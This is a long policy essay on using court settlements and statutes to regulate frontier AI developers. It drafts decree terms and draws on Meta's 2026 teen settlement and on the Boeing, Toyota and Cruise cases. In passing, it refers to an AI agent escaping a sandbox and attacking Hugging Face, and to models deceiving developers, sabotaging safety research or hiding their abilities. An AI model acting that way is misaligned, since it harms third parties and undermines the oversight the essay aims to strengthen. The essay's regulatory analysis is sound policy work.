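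Whether a state's AI decree survived a federal ban on state AI regulation would depend on how Congress worded the ban. California's claims against OpenAI rest on consumer law and public nuisance, which apply to every kind of business, and the 2025 proposal made some allowance for general laws. A decree based on those claims would probably be safer than one based on the state's statute for frontier developers. A state could add a clause that continues the company's duties as a contract if the decree ends, but a federal law that overrode the duties might override the contract too.

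### Terms that keep an order current

Review dates are the simplest protection against outdated terms. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months continued, task length would grow by a factor of

2^(*t*/3.6)

in *t* months. The table shows how much would change between reviews.

| Time between reviews | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
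| 2 years | 100 times |

The trend toward models working for longer may slow down or speed up. It makes tests and thresholds obsolete, but not a rule such as "no connection outside the sandbox". Reviewing the tests and thresholds every six months seems reasonable, because a yearly review could leave a company using a test that its models had long since mastered.

Frequent reviews keep the company from planning and force officials to bargain again over points they have already won. The decree also has to specify what happens if the two sides can't agree on a change. If the old term stays in force, the company gains by refusing every change. If the state's new term takes effect, the company will fear that it has agreed to whatever the state later demands, so it would probably accept this arrangement only for a narrow list of technical terms.

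Requiring a company to follow the current version of a named outside standard would avoid some of this bargaining. After the appeals court ruling on its data breach, Wyndham settled with the FTC in 2015 and agreed to yearly audits against the payment card industry's security standard, which the industry revises periodically. Under this arrangement, specialists update the requirements, and the company can't easily object to a rule that its whole industry follows.

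A federal injunction that relies on an outside document may violate Rule 65(d). Randolph notes in an opinion that the federal appeals courts disagree about whether physically attaching the document is enough to comply, and a reference to a standard that nobody has written yet looks even harder to defend. Politics can also change a standard. The AI Action Plan directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation and climate change from its AI risk framework. The parties can reduce both risks by copying a dated version of the standard into the decree as the minimum and adding later improvements by court order.

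An order with a short, renewable term is less likely to survive through inertia after it becomes obsolete. The Justice Department learned this from antitrust decrees that had no end date. In 1979 it began limiting most new decrees to ten years, and in 2018 it began reviewing nearly 1,300 old ones still in force. FTC consumer protection orders usually last 20 years, and the period restarts if the government files a complaint alleging a violation.

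Four years would be a more sensible first term for an AI order. But if renewal required the developer's consent, the developer could wait for the order to expire, perhaps under a friendlier government. The order should therefore renew automatically unless the developer persuades a judge that it is no longer necessary.

Having several enforcers protects best against political change. In 2007 a group of states asked for an extension of Microsoft's antitrust judgment, the Justice Department opposed it, and the judge granted part of what the states wanted. Suppose that each enforcer has a 30% chance of abandoning an order after an election. With one enforcer, the order has a 30% chance of losing its only defender. With three that decide independently, the chance that all of them abandon it is

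0.3³ = 2.7%.

The real figure would be higher, because the same national election or lobbying campaign can influence several states at once. A mix of states with different parties in power would help lower it.

Having more enforcers also makes useful changes to the order harder. If each of three states has a 90% chance of accepting a sensible update, all three will accept it only 73% of the time. With ten states, the figure falls to 35%. The parties should therefore let each state enforce the order alone but allow a majority to approve updates.

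The following terms combine these ideas. Their numbers are invented:

1. Every six months, the technical committee shall report which tests, thresholds and definitions in this decree no longer serve their purpose, and shall propose replacements.
2. If a majority of the signing states approves a replacement, the parties shall submit it to the court within 14 days. The company may object only on the ground that the replacement is technically unworkable or goes beyond the purpose stated in this decree. Until the court rules, the company shall follow the stricter version.
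3. This decree lasts for four years. It then renews for two years at a time unless the company shows that it has complied throughout the previous two years and that another law imposes equivalent duties.
4. The company shall not sell, license or otherwise transfer the weights of a covered model until the recipient has agreed before the court to obey this decree.
5. Each signing state may enforce this decree alone. No state may release the company from its duties to another.
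6. Only the court may change this decree.

The last paragraph would have prevented most of the argument over Meta's order. The second paragraph would be the hardest to negotiate, because the developer would have to follow a stricter rule before a judge had approved it. A state could make the rule more acceptable by limiting it to containment and monitoring, so that an update could never delay a release. The fourth paragraph would need an exception if the developer publishes its model weights for anyone to download, since it could not bring every user before a court.

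## Reaching the developers that did not settle

A decree binds only the company that signed it, even if the parties keep it up to date. Suppose OpenAI had to wait 60 days before each release so that outside experts could test the model, while Anthropic and Google did not. Some of OpenAI's customers would switch to its competitors' newer models, so its lawyers would resist the delay much harder than a rule that costs the company little.

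Meta similarly argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teens who face restrictions on one app move to another. Its August 2026 settlement with the states therefore includes an unusual term under which, if competitors accept similar duties, Meta's own duties become stricter and it may owe the states about $5 billion more.

### What Meta agreed to

Thirty-three states sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had designed its apps to ensnare young people, misled the public about the risks and illegally collected data from children under 13. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, and they settled eight days later. Attorneys general from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined the settlement, for a total of 51. Meta counts 52 because it includes Texas, which made a separate deal worth about $1 billion, according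 to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. Florida and New Mexico did not join.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the settlement as a consent judgment. Meta, which denied liability, owes the 51 jurisdictions about $12.2 billion in guaranteed payments, plus another $5 billion that depends on what its competitors do. According to PPC Land (2026), Meta will pay most of the guaranteed money in ten yearly installments that total $11.7 billion, and the rest covers the states' legal costs and older claims over Cambridge Analytica. Meta took in $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, so each installment equals less than two days of advertising revenue.

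The terms for users under 18 are specific:

- Facebook and Instagram together allow two hours of use a day, and only a parent can loosen the limit.
- Both apps block teens from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messages and settings.
- Teens don't see how many likes a post has unless a parent changes the setting.
- Teens can choose a chronological feed that Meta's algorithms have not personalized.
- Within a year, age checks that Meta buys from outside vendors may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17.

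A judge could enforce most of these terms without hearing experts argue about what is reasonable. The agreement even defines the long videos that don't count toward the two hours. They must last at least 22 minutes, and Meta must have determined that nobody padded them to reach that length. But precise terms can still leave out important things. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, who points out that the settlement does not address infinite scroll.

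Meta must also pay for an independent auditor, whom it chooses jointly with a committee of up to six attorneys general. The auditor can question staff, read internal documents, examine raw data and take concerns directly to the committee. The auditor's recommendations are generally not binding, but if the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a correction plan within 30 days and get the auditor's approval within 90.

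These rules are stronger than the ones that let Facebook pick its own assessor, which gave it a clean report after the Cambridge Analytica sale. But the auditor's job ends after five yearly reports, while many of Meta's duties last ten years. The public will also see little of the evidence. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. The auditor must publish a summary of each report that omits anything Meta considers proprietary.

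### How the rival clause works

The clause has one test for tightening Meta's duties and a further test for the extra money. PPC Land and ComplexDiscovery describe the steps:

1. The agreement names three competitors: Snap, TikTok and YouTube. A new app joins them if it has at least 5 million American teenage users a month for four months in a row and they spend an average of at least 30 minutes a day on it. AI chatbots don't count.
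2. Each competitor must come under "substantively equivalent" limits on daily and nighttime use. It can sign a binding commitment with the state, become subject to a law, or adopt the limits voluntarily and have an independent auditor certify them.
3. Each must also have age checks at least as strict as Meta's and at least five years of outside audits.
4. Once all of them meet these conditions, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app and two hours in total. Its night block then runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
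5. A state gets its extra money only if every named competitor with annual profits above $10 billion also owes it at least as much as Meta's extra payments to that state. A settlement with a group of states can meet this condition too.
6. A state that has not met the conditions by August 2036 loses the extra money for good.

New Jersey, for example, will receive $526 million from Meta in any case. It can receive another $226 million, for a total of $752 million, only if all three competitors come under equivalent limits and each one that is profitable enough pays the state at least $226 million.

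Conversely, if a state gives one of the three competitors easier terms on age checks, time limits or accountability, another clause requires it to loosen Meta's terms to match.

Meta could gain from this arrangement. The extra payments would be about $500 million a year, or 0.2% of its advertising revenue at the mid-2026 rate. If binding TikTok and YouTube kept even a small share of Meta's users from leaving, Meta might earn back more than that, although the stricter limits would also reduce the time teenagers spend on its platforms. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, make a similar point and add that the deal leaves Meta's core recommendation business largely intact.

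The competitors gain nothing from the clause itself, so they have a reason to sign only if they fear a lawsuit. The clause gives the states a $5 billion incentive to sue. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, told all three competitors "You're next" on the day of the settlement, according to Fortune (2026). AEI, a think tank, describes the clause as an off-ramp that lets Google and TikTok pay the states and change their designs instead of going to court.

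### What the competitors did next

In September, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, rejected joining the Meta settlement and said YouTube already had safeguards, according to Daily Sabah's *YouTube CEO rejects joining Meta child safety settlement* (2026).

TikTok settled with Alabama the same week, just before a trial. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) lists a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and a ban on cosmetic surgery filters, all of which resemble Meta's terms. But in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) judges TikTok's product commitments much weaker than Meta's, even though some of the wording is identical.

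TikTok's deal also includes a conditional payment, giving Alabama $116 million at first and another $184 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. The two deals therefore give Alabama conflicting incentives. Meta will pay the state more if TikTok accepts terms as strict as Meta's, while TikTok will pay it more if other states settle, which they may do on terms as weak as those in Alabama's TikTok deal. If TikTok's terms are in fact easier on age checks, time limits or accountability, Meta can also ask Alabama to loosen Meta's terms.

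In November YouTube agreed in principle to pay about $3 billion to thousands of school districts and to add safeguards for teens, according to Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026). The deal depends on a majority of the districts signing. The money would go to schools rather than states, so it probably wouldn't count toward Meta's extra payments. The safeguards would count only if they matched Meta's limits and YouTube also accepted the audits. Meta, TikTok and Snap still face a trial in February in a case involving a school district in Tucson, Arizona.

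Three months after the settlement, the clause had therefore not tightened Meta's limits anywhere. Snap does not seem to have settled with the states. This is an early result, since the clause has nearly ten years left, but YouTube's refusal already shows a flaw in the design, which is that any one of the three companies can stop Meta's stricter limits from taking effect by holding out.

### A rival clause for AI developers

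A clause like this could help a state obtain terms that a developer would otherwise refuse. The developer in the earlier example would give up at most $1.3 billion to avoid a trial, and a 60-day delay cost it $1.1 billion because customers could go elsewhere. If each delay cost it only $0.2 billion because its competitors had to wait too, it could accept six delays instead of one.

The clause should cover only duties that put the company at a disadvantage. Hugging Face would have been no safer if OpenAI had waited for Google before repairing its sandbox. A draft might read as follows, again with invented numbers for the wait and the 80% share:

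1. The company shall obey the duties on containment, logs and incident reports from the day the court enters this decree, whatever its competitors do.
2. A "competitor" is any other developer that offers customers in this state a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.
3. A competitor is "bound" if a law or a court order requires it to give outside experts 60 days to test each new model before release, and a public authority can penalize it for a breach.
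4. The company shall observe the same 60-day wait while bound competitors receive at least 80% of all competitors' revenue from such models in the United States.
5. The company shall owe the state no payment that depends on what a competitor signs.

The third paragraph leaves out voluntary adoption, which Meta's agreement accepts if an auditor certifies it. Outsiders can't see whether an AI developer gave its testers the real model, whereas any teenager can tell whether TikTok has locked them out at midnight. The developer could also withdraw its promise, so the promise would be a poor reason to hold competitors to a permanent wait.

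The fourth paragraph prevents a single company from blocking the rule. If each of five competitors has an independent 60% chance of becoming bound, there is an 8% chance that all five will be bound and a 34% chance that at least four will. Measuring by revenue also keeps a small company from holding up the others.

The last paragraph removes what Keller calls a "bounty", a payment to state officials for imposing rules on a company's competitors. She has found no precedent for it. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the money encourages states to pursue those competitors. To collect it, a state might sue a developer whose conduct didn't justify a suit, or accept a weak settlement as "equivalent".

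An AI decree should also omit Meta's right to easier terms, at least for containment. Otherwise, one state's weak deal with one developer could lower the safeguards at another.

### Developers that the clause can't reach

The draft would not work against every competitor. A Chinese developer with no office or assets in the United States could ignore a state's lawsuit, and a judge would have little to seize. TikTok was easier to reach because it wanted to keep its American users and had an American joint venture. The state could still block a foreign developer's sales to local customers, or require the American cloud companies that host its models to check whether the developer had tested them.

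Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder still. An American company can run one on its own machines without buying anything from the developer, and the developer can't withdraw copies after release. Requiring a test before release would work if a court could reach the developer, but a later order to stop offering the model would achieve little.

The draft also measures the market by revenue, which leaves out free downloads. Under paragraph 4, 80% of the market could therefore count as bound while many customers were switching to a free model that nobody had tested. If the state counted downloads as well, a foreign developer that would never sign could keep the rule from taking effect. It seems better to accept the first risk and let the company ask the court for relief if it can show that it is losing customers to untested models.

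Even American competitors could gain an advantage during the wait. While outside experts tested its new model, a developer could use that model internally to write code and help build the next one. A 60-day rule on releases would not affect this work, so a developer that cared more about research than sales might sign readily because it would lose little. To prevent this, the rule would also have to cover internal use, which is much harder to check.

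Finally, each developer should make its agreement with the state rather than with other developers, because competitors that agree among themselves to delay their products risk an antitrust case.

The 1998 tobacco settlement reached outsiders another way, through state law. The largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their marketing. They feared that smaller makers, who owed nothing, would undercut their prices. The settlement allowed their payments to fall if they lost market share to those makers. A state could protect its payments by passing and enforcing a law that made every company outside the settlement deposit a set amount per cigarette as security for future claims. The settling states passed such laws.

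This approach suits AI better than Meta's clause because it doesn't require every competitor to agree. A state could pass a law requiring each developer that sells a frontier model there either to accept the decree's safety duties or to set aside money for the harm its models might cause. The law would not cover models offered as free downloads, and developers would probably challenge it in court. But companies would no longer save money by refusing to settle.

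### The objection to making policy by settlement

Critics of the Meta deal object both to its rules and to how the states made them. Keller argues that the First Amendment bars many of the social media laws that state legislators have proposed, and that settlements let officials get the same results anyway. She calls the agreements "backroom deals" that affected users, including children, have no meaningful chance to challenge. Platformer, a technology newsletter, says rules on late-night notifications should be left to Congress.

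The speed of the court's approval supports Keller. The parties filed their request on August 26, and the judge signed the judgment the same day. The docket had first listed September 9 as the deadline for responses, according to ComplexDiscovery. The FTC would have taken public comment on a consent order for thirty days.

The agreement will also burden people who had no part in negotiating it. EFF points out that Meta must check the age of adults as well as teens, and that the agreement sets no limit on how often Meta may mistake an adult for a minor. EFF also thinks that Meta has given up constitutional defenses it could have used against a law, and that a state can therefore press it to hide posts on topics such as sexual health.

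Defenders can answer that voters elect most attorneys general, that officials from both parties signed, and that Congress had years to act and did not. They can also argue that a settlement binds only a company that agreed to it. That argument is weaker when a company signs mid-trial with billions of dollars at stake, and the company's agreement does nothing for the users.

A stronger reply is that settlements let governments try out rules that others can later copy or reject. TikTok's agreement with Alabama borrowed wording from Meta's. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), Alabama was also the first state to settle with the gaming platform Roblox, and its agreement entitles it to any better terms that other states obtain later. In the tobacco case, legislatures passed laws that extended part of the settlement to companies that had never signed it. But those legislatures had a strong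 financial reason to do so, so their votes were not a neutral judgment on the settlement.

The free speech objection matters less for most of the AI duties discussed so far because they don't limit what anyone can say or read. A rule that keeps a model under test off the internet is one example. The objection would matter more if a state used a settlement to decide which political or medical questions a chatbot may answer. Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expect attorneys general to put more pressure on chatbot companies, and those cases may well involve such terms.

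The objection to secrecy applies to containment too. OpenAI and California could agree on rules for AI agents without hearing from Hugging Face or anyone else the agents attacked. The state could publish the proposed decree, ask the judge to wait thirty days for comments, and answer the main ones in writing. It could withhold a technical annex if publishing it would help attackers. A month is a short delay for an order meant to last four years, and outside engineers might find a gap in the draft, such as the missing duty to replace stolen passwords.

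### What a statute can do

A statute applies even to developers that would never settle. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The law addresses catastrophic risks, which *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

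The first public complaint came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53.

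OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said the framework required the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods). It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in tests. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

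That concession weakens OpenAI's defense, because the company excused itself from a safeguard based on something it couldn't reliably measure. But the ambiguity would still help it in court, as the word "integrated" helped Microsoft. Under SB 53 the developer writes the rule, so it can gain from its own vague drafting. A settlement could prevent this by requiring the safeguards unless an agreed test shows the model lacks long-range autonomy.

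Nolan reports that the California Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public case over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed by early December. The state's November suit against OpenAI relied on consumer and nuisance law rather than SB 53. That choice is understandable, because SB 53 allows penalties of only up to $1 million per violation, which our example developer takes in every eight minutes, while the older laws give a judge clear power to order changes in how the company tests its models.

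SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. As enacted, the law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts as one if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody seems to have been hurt in July. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have disputed whether the incident met each of these conditions, none of which appears in the third draft.

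New York's RAISE Act, with its 72-hour reporting deadline, doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it leaves developers to write most of their own safety rules.

### The White House accord

The White House chose a voluntary accord in September 2026. Such an accord can cover companies in every state at once without a lawsuit or a vote in Congress, but it carries no penalty of its own. The White House had used the same method in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to test their models before release.

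| | Settlement | State statute | Voluntary accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The company that signs | Every developer that meets the definition and is within the state's reach | Companies that choose to join |
| Speed | 34 months from complaint to judgment in Meta's case | About a year from bill to effective date for SB 53 | As fast as the companies agree |
| Detail | Can set exact limits for one company's systems | Leaves most safety rules to the developer | Whatever the companies accept |
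| Enforcement | Contempt and any agreed penalties | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 | None under the accord itself |

In the table, SB 53 took less than half as long as the Meta case, which undermines the common argument that settlements are faster than legislation. SB 53's history is longer than the table shows, though, because California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A settlement can also be much quicker when the company has an urgent reason to sign, such as a deal that needs the state's approval.

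The accord could still become enforceable in part. A developer that told customers it followed the accord but didn't could face a deception claim. A state that is already suing a developer could copy the accord's clearest promises into a decree. The developer would find it awkward to call those promises unreasonable after accepting them at the White House.

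## What safety settlements did at Boeing, Toyota and Cruise

Most of the settlements described so far concerned privacy, competition or teenagers' use of social media. They offer little evidence about whether a settlement can prevent a fatal accident, because Google could still disable its cookies and Microsoft could still rewrite its documents after a delay. The settlements with Boeing, Toyota and the self-driving car developer Cruise offer better evidence. Each company admitted misleading others about a danger and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop a charge if the company keeps its promises.

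### Boeing's first agreement

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after takeoff, killing 346 people. Both had MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it for one unusual high-speed maneuver and later extended it to almost the plane's whole range of speeds. Two Boeing pilots hid this change from the officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who decided how much training airline pilots needed. As a result, airlines could train their pilots for a few hours on a tablet instead of in a flight simulator.

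In January 2021, Boeing admitted conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed to pay $2.5 billion under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021). About 70% of that was compensation for airlines, minus anything Boeing had already paid them, and $500 million was for the victims' families. The criminal penalty of $243.6 million only canceled Boeing's gain, because it equaled the company's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training.

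Boeing's main continuing duty was to run a program to "prevent and detect violations of the U.S. fraud laws". The program covered what Boeing told regulators and airlines, not how it built planes. Prosecutors did not require an outside monitor. They reasoned that the deception involved few employees and no senior managers, and that other Boeing staff had told a different group of FAA officials about the change to MCAS. Boeing therefore reported on its own progress at least every three months.

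The victims' families asked the court to add a monitor. In February 2023 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that he had no authority to add conditions to the agreement, as Nicodemus (2023) reports.

### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets. Workers had closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place, and Boeing could find no record that anyone had opened it.

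The agreement gave prosecutors six more months after the term to look for a breach, and they declared one on May 14. Their letter to the judge did not mention the Alaska Airlines flight, according to MPR News' *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution after 2 fatal 737 Max crashes* (2024). The prosecutors' detailed reasons appear in an attachment to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). They describe three problems in Boeing's factories:

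- Workers often completed assembly steps out of order, which made defects more likely. Boeing identified this risk in several reviews between 2021 and 2023, but senior executives gave priority to keeping planes moving through the factory.
- Workers removed parts without creating the record that would have triggered a check of the reinstallation. Boeing received many reports of this, and the FAA had raised the issue repeatedly since 2019.
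- Workers marked tasks as complete when they were not. Boeing received hundreds of reports about improper marking and responded with training, but did not test well enough whether the training worked.

Boeing's compliance department was running an anti-fraud program at the time but took no part in the reviews of out-of-order work. Boeing based its statements to the FAA on records the factory produced. It had to certify that each plane was airworthy, and a missing or false record could make that certificate false.

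Boeing disputed the breach, and the attachment presents these findings as the prosecutors' view. A commentator for the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) thought the door plug accident motivated the decision at least as much as any material breach. That may be true, since prosecutors had received Boeing's reports for three years before they acted. But the missing record on the Alaska Airlines plane was an example of a problem Boeing already knew about.

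### A second deal without a monitor

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve three years of probation, hire an independent monitor for three years, pay another $243.6 million and spend $455 million on compliance, according to Radical Compliance's *A Look at Boeing's Plea Agreement*. Judge O'Connor rejected the deal in December, objecting to a diversity provision for choosing the monitor and to the court's small role in supervising Boeing.

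The administration had changed by the time the two sides returned to court. In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing. The new agreement kept the fine and the spending on compliance, added $444.5 million for the families, and replaced the monitor with a consultant whom Boeing would propose and prosecutors would approve. The consultant cannot review how Boeing designs or manufactures planes. Boeing can reject any recommendation if it explains why, and the consultant's reports are normally confidential.

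O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, although he agreed with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for safety, FlightGlobal reports. He also rejected the department's argument that it might lose a trial, calling it "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime, according to The Texas Lawbook. But he concluded that precedent did not let him refuse the dismissal.

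The families appealed and lost in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The court held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so the families could no longer challenge it, and that the law on crime victims' rights gave the court no power to review the reasons for the dismissal. It denied a rehearing on May 22, 2026, and its decision took effect on June 18, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case history, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, which listed no further appeal in late July. In August, Boeing's directors also defeated a shareholder suit over the door plug, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

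### What the agreement changed at Boeing

Boeing improved its compliance work during the first agreement. Prosecutors credited it with a more independent compliance office and mandatory training on honesty toward regulators. But Boeing had started making changes before it signed. It had appointed its first global compliance chief in May 2020, created a board safety committee and reorganized its engineers. The agreement may have kept these changes going.

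The agreement did not prevent the door plug accident, and it is hard to know whether a monitor would have. A monitor with a mandate limited to fraud could not have told Boeing how to attach a panel, but it could have compared removal records with the work mechanics had done. Checking a sample of planes might have revealed the missing records. But FAA officials had complained about such records for years, and the problem continued.

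The FAA also had much more immediate power than the prosecutors. It grounded 171 planes the day after the accident and capped MAX production at 38 planes a month for 21 months. The prosecutors took 130 days to declare a breach. They later judged that Boeing's program had improved and credited this partly to closer FAA oversight since January 2024. Any safety gains after the accident are therefore at least as likely to have come from the regulator as from the settlement.

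### Toyota's monitor

Toyota's agreement included an outside monitor, which Boeing's lacked. Some Toyota cars had accelerated without warning because floor mats trapped the gas pedal or the pedal stuck. Toyota admitted that it had misled consumers about both problems. It had also tried to limit its floor mat recalls even though other models had the same hazard, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2014). The road-safety regulator had fined Toyota about $66 million for slow recalls and reports. In March 2014 the company agreed to pay $1.2 billion, and prosecutors deferred a fraud charge for three years.

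The monitor was David Kelley, a former federal prosecutor, whom the Justice Department appointed that August (Automotive Fleet's *Former U.S. Attorney to Monitor Toyota Safety* (2014)). Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Toyota Motor Corporation* (2014), he could review three things:

1. whether Toyota's procedures ensured that its public statements about safety in the United States were accurate
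2. whether information about American accidents reached Toyota's engineers and two senior safety and quality executives
3. whether Toyota prepared certain technical reports from the field as the regulations required

Kelley could not review whether Toyota's decisions under the safety regulations were correct. Within his three subjects, however, he could read documents and interview staff in the United States and attend meetings, and employees could call him anonymously. He reported at least every four months. Toyota had to adopt each of his recommendations unless prosecutors excused it from doing so, whereas Boeing decides for itself whether to follow its consultant's advice.

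The monitoring ended on August 7, 2017, and prosecutors asked the court the next day to dismiss the charge, according to Automotive Fleet. They could have extended the agreement for up to a year if they had found a violation. They didn't, which is modest evidence that Toyota kept its promises. Kelley's reports were confidential, so outsiders can't tell what he found or what Toyota changed because of him. Toyota (2014) had already mentioned better quality control and four more weeks to develop each new vehicle on the day it signed the agreement, months before he started.

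In 2021 Toyota also agreed to pay $180 million for delays in reporting emissions defects, a matter outside Kelley's three subjects. The delays ran from 2005 until late 2015, by which time Kelley had been monitoring Toyota for more than a year. They were not his failure, since his job concerned safety, but they suggest that a monitor's influence may not spread far beyond the subjects in the agreement.

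### Why three quiet years prove little

Even a term with no serious accident would not show that a settlement had worked. Suppose that a company has one serious accident every three years on average and that accidents are independent. If a settlement changes nothing, the chance of a three-year term without an accident is

e⁻¹ ≈ 37%.

If the settlement halves the danger, the chance of three quiet years rises to 61%. So someone who initially thought the settlement was equally likely to halve the danger or do nothing should be only 62% confident that it worked after seeing three quiet years.

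Smaller failures show sooner whether a company has improved, because there are more of them. If the company normally has 12 near misses in three years, there is only about a 5% chance that it will have six or fewer in the next three without any improvement. An AI decree should therefore track minor escapes, missing records and late reports as well as disasters. As with the error count at Microsoft, the counts are comparable over time only if the technical committee's drills continue at the same rate.

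### Cruise's incomplete report

Cruise, a unit of General Motors, is the closest of the three companies to an AI developer. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system failed to detect her underneath, so the car began to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

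Cruise employees met officials from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, by video call the next morning. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the dragging from being shown, and the employees did not mention it. The company's written report that afternoon also left it out. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* says that Cruise sent the regulator the full video the same day but never corrected the report. It adds that a second report, ten days after the crash, did not mention the dragging either.

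NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash* (2024). The consent order, which was to last at least two years, required Cruise to plan how to improve its crash reports, meet with the regulator quarterly, and regularly submit data on its cars' mileage, software changes and traffic violations. In November, Cruise signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement that required it to pay a $500,000 fine, create a safety compliance program and report on the program to prosecutors every year.

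Less than a month later, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. The two settlements had hardly begun, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the duties they imposed made the cars safer or Cruise's reports more honest. There is also no good reason to think that $2 million in fines ended a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion.

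California's motor vehicle agency had a much clearer effect. It suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars 22 days after the crash, and Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide. By the end of 2023, Cruise had recalled 950 cars to change their software and cut about a quarter of its staff, and its chief executive had resigned. The people its internal investigation held responsible for the false report had also left before the prosecutors' settlement. The settlements came about a year after the crash and mostly required reports from a company that had already changed.

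### Lessons for an AI decree

All three cases were about deception, and their terms mainly required the companies to be more truthful, but a company can report its risks honestly and still take them. If California settled only its claim that OpenAI had misled the public, OpenAI might describe its sandbox more accurately but leave it weak.

Boeing's experience also suggests that a compliance office needs to take part in technical decisions. At an AI developer, a compliance officer who reviewed only public statements might never learn that engineers had turned off a monitor. A decree could require the officer to attend meetings where staff approve high-risk tests and to check the test logs against the approvals afterwards.

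Cruise's video shows that giving a regulator the raw facts doesn't guarantee an accurate report. A developer could send California millions of log entries and leave the state to find the escape. Two additional terms, with invented time limits, could address this problem and the late discovery of a breach:

> If an employee or contractor learns that a report under this decree is wrong or incomplete, the company shall correct it in writing within 24 hours. Sending the underlying data does not replace a correction. For two years after this decree ends, the state may seek penalties for any breach that occurred while it was in force.

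The second term is modeled on Boeing's agreement, which gave prosecutors six months after it expired to find a breach. Without that window, they would have had only two days to do so after the door plug blew out.

The Boeing case also supports choosing a consent decree over a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors alone could decide whether Boeing had broken its promises and what the consequences should be. They had a signed confession and a breach, but dropped the charge despite the judge's criticism. Under a decree with several enforcers and fixed penalties, one office could not have released Boeing so easily.

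Victims have little control under either instrument. The Boeing families had a statutory right to confer with prosecutors but could not obtain a monitor or a trial. An AI decree could at least require the state to notify and hear from the companies harmed by an escape before agreeing to weaken the terms.

### What airlines and carmakers have that AI lacks

Specialized regulators already oversaw Boeing, Toyota and Cruise when the companies settled. Frontier developers in the United States are subject to only a small part of such oversight.

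| | Planes and cars | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Planes must match an approved design, and cars must meet federal safety standards | Developers write most of their own safety rules |
| Accident investigation | Public investigators can examine the vehicle and question the company | No agency has this as its regular job |
| Power to stop | Officials can ground planes, order recalls and suspend permits for driverless cars | A state usually has to persuade a judge |
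| Record of failures | Agencies collect data on crashes, flights and miles traveled | An escape may go unnoticed, and many go unpublished |

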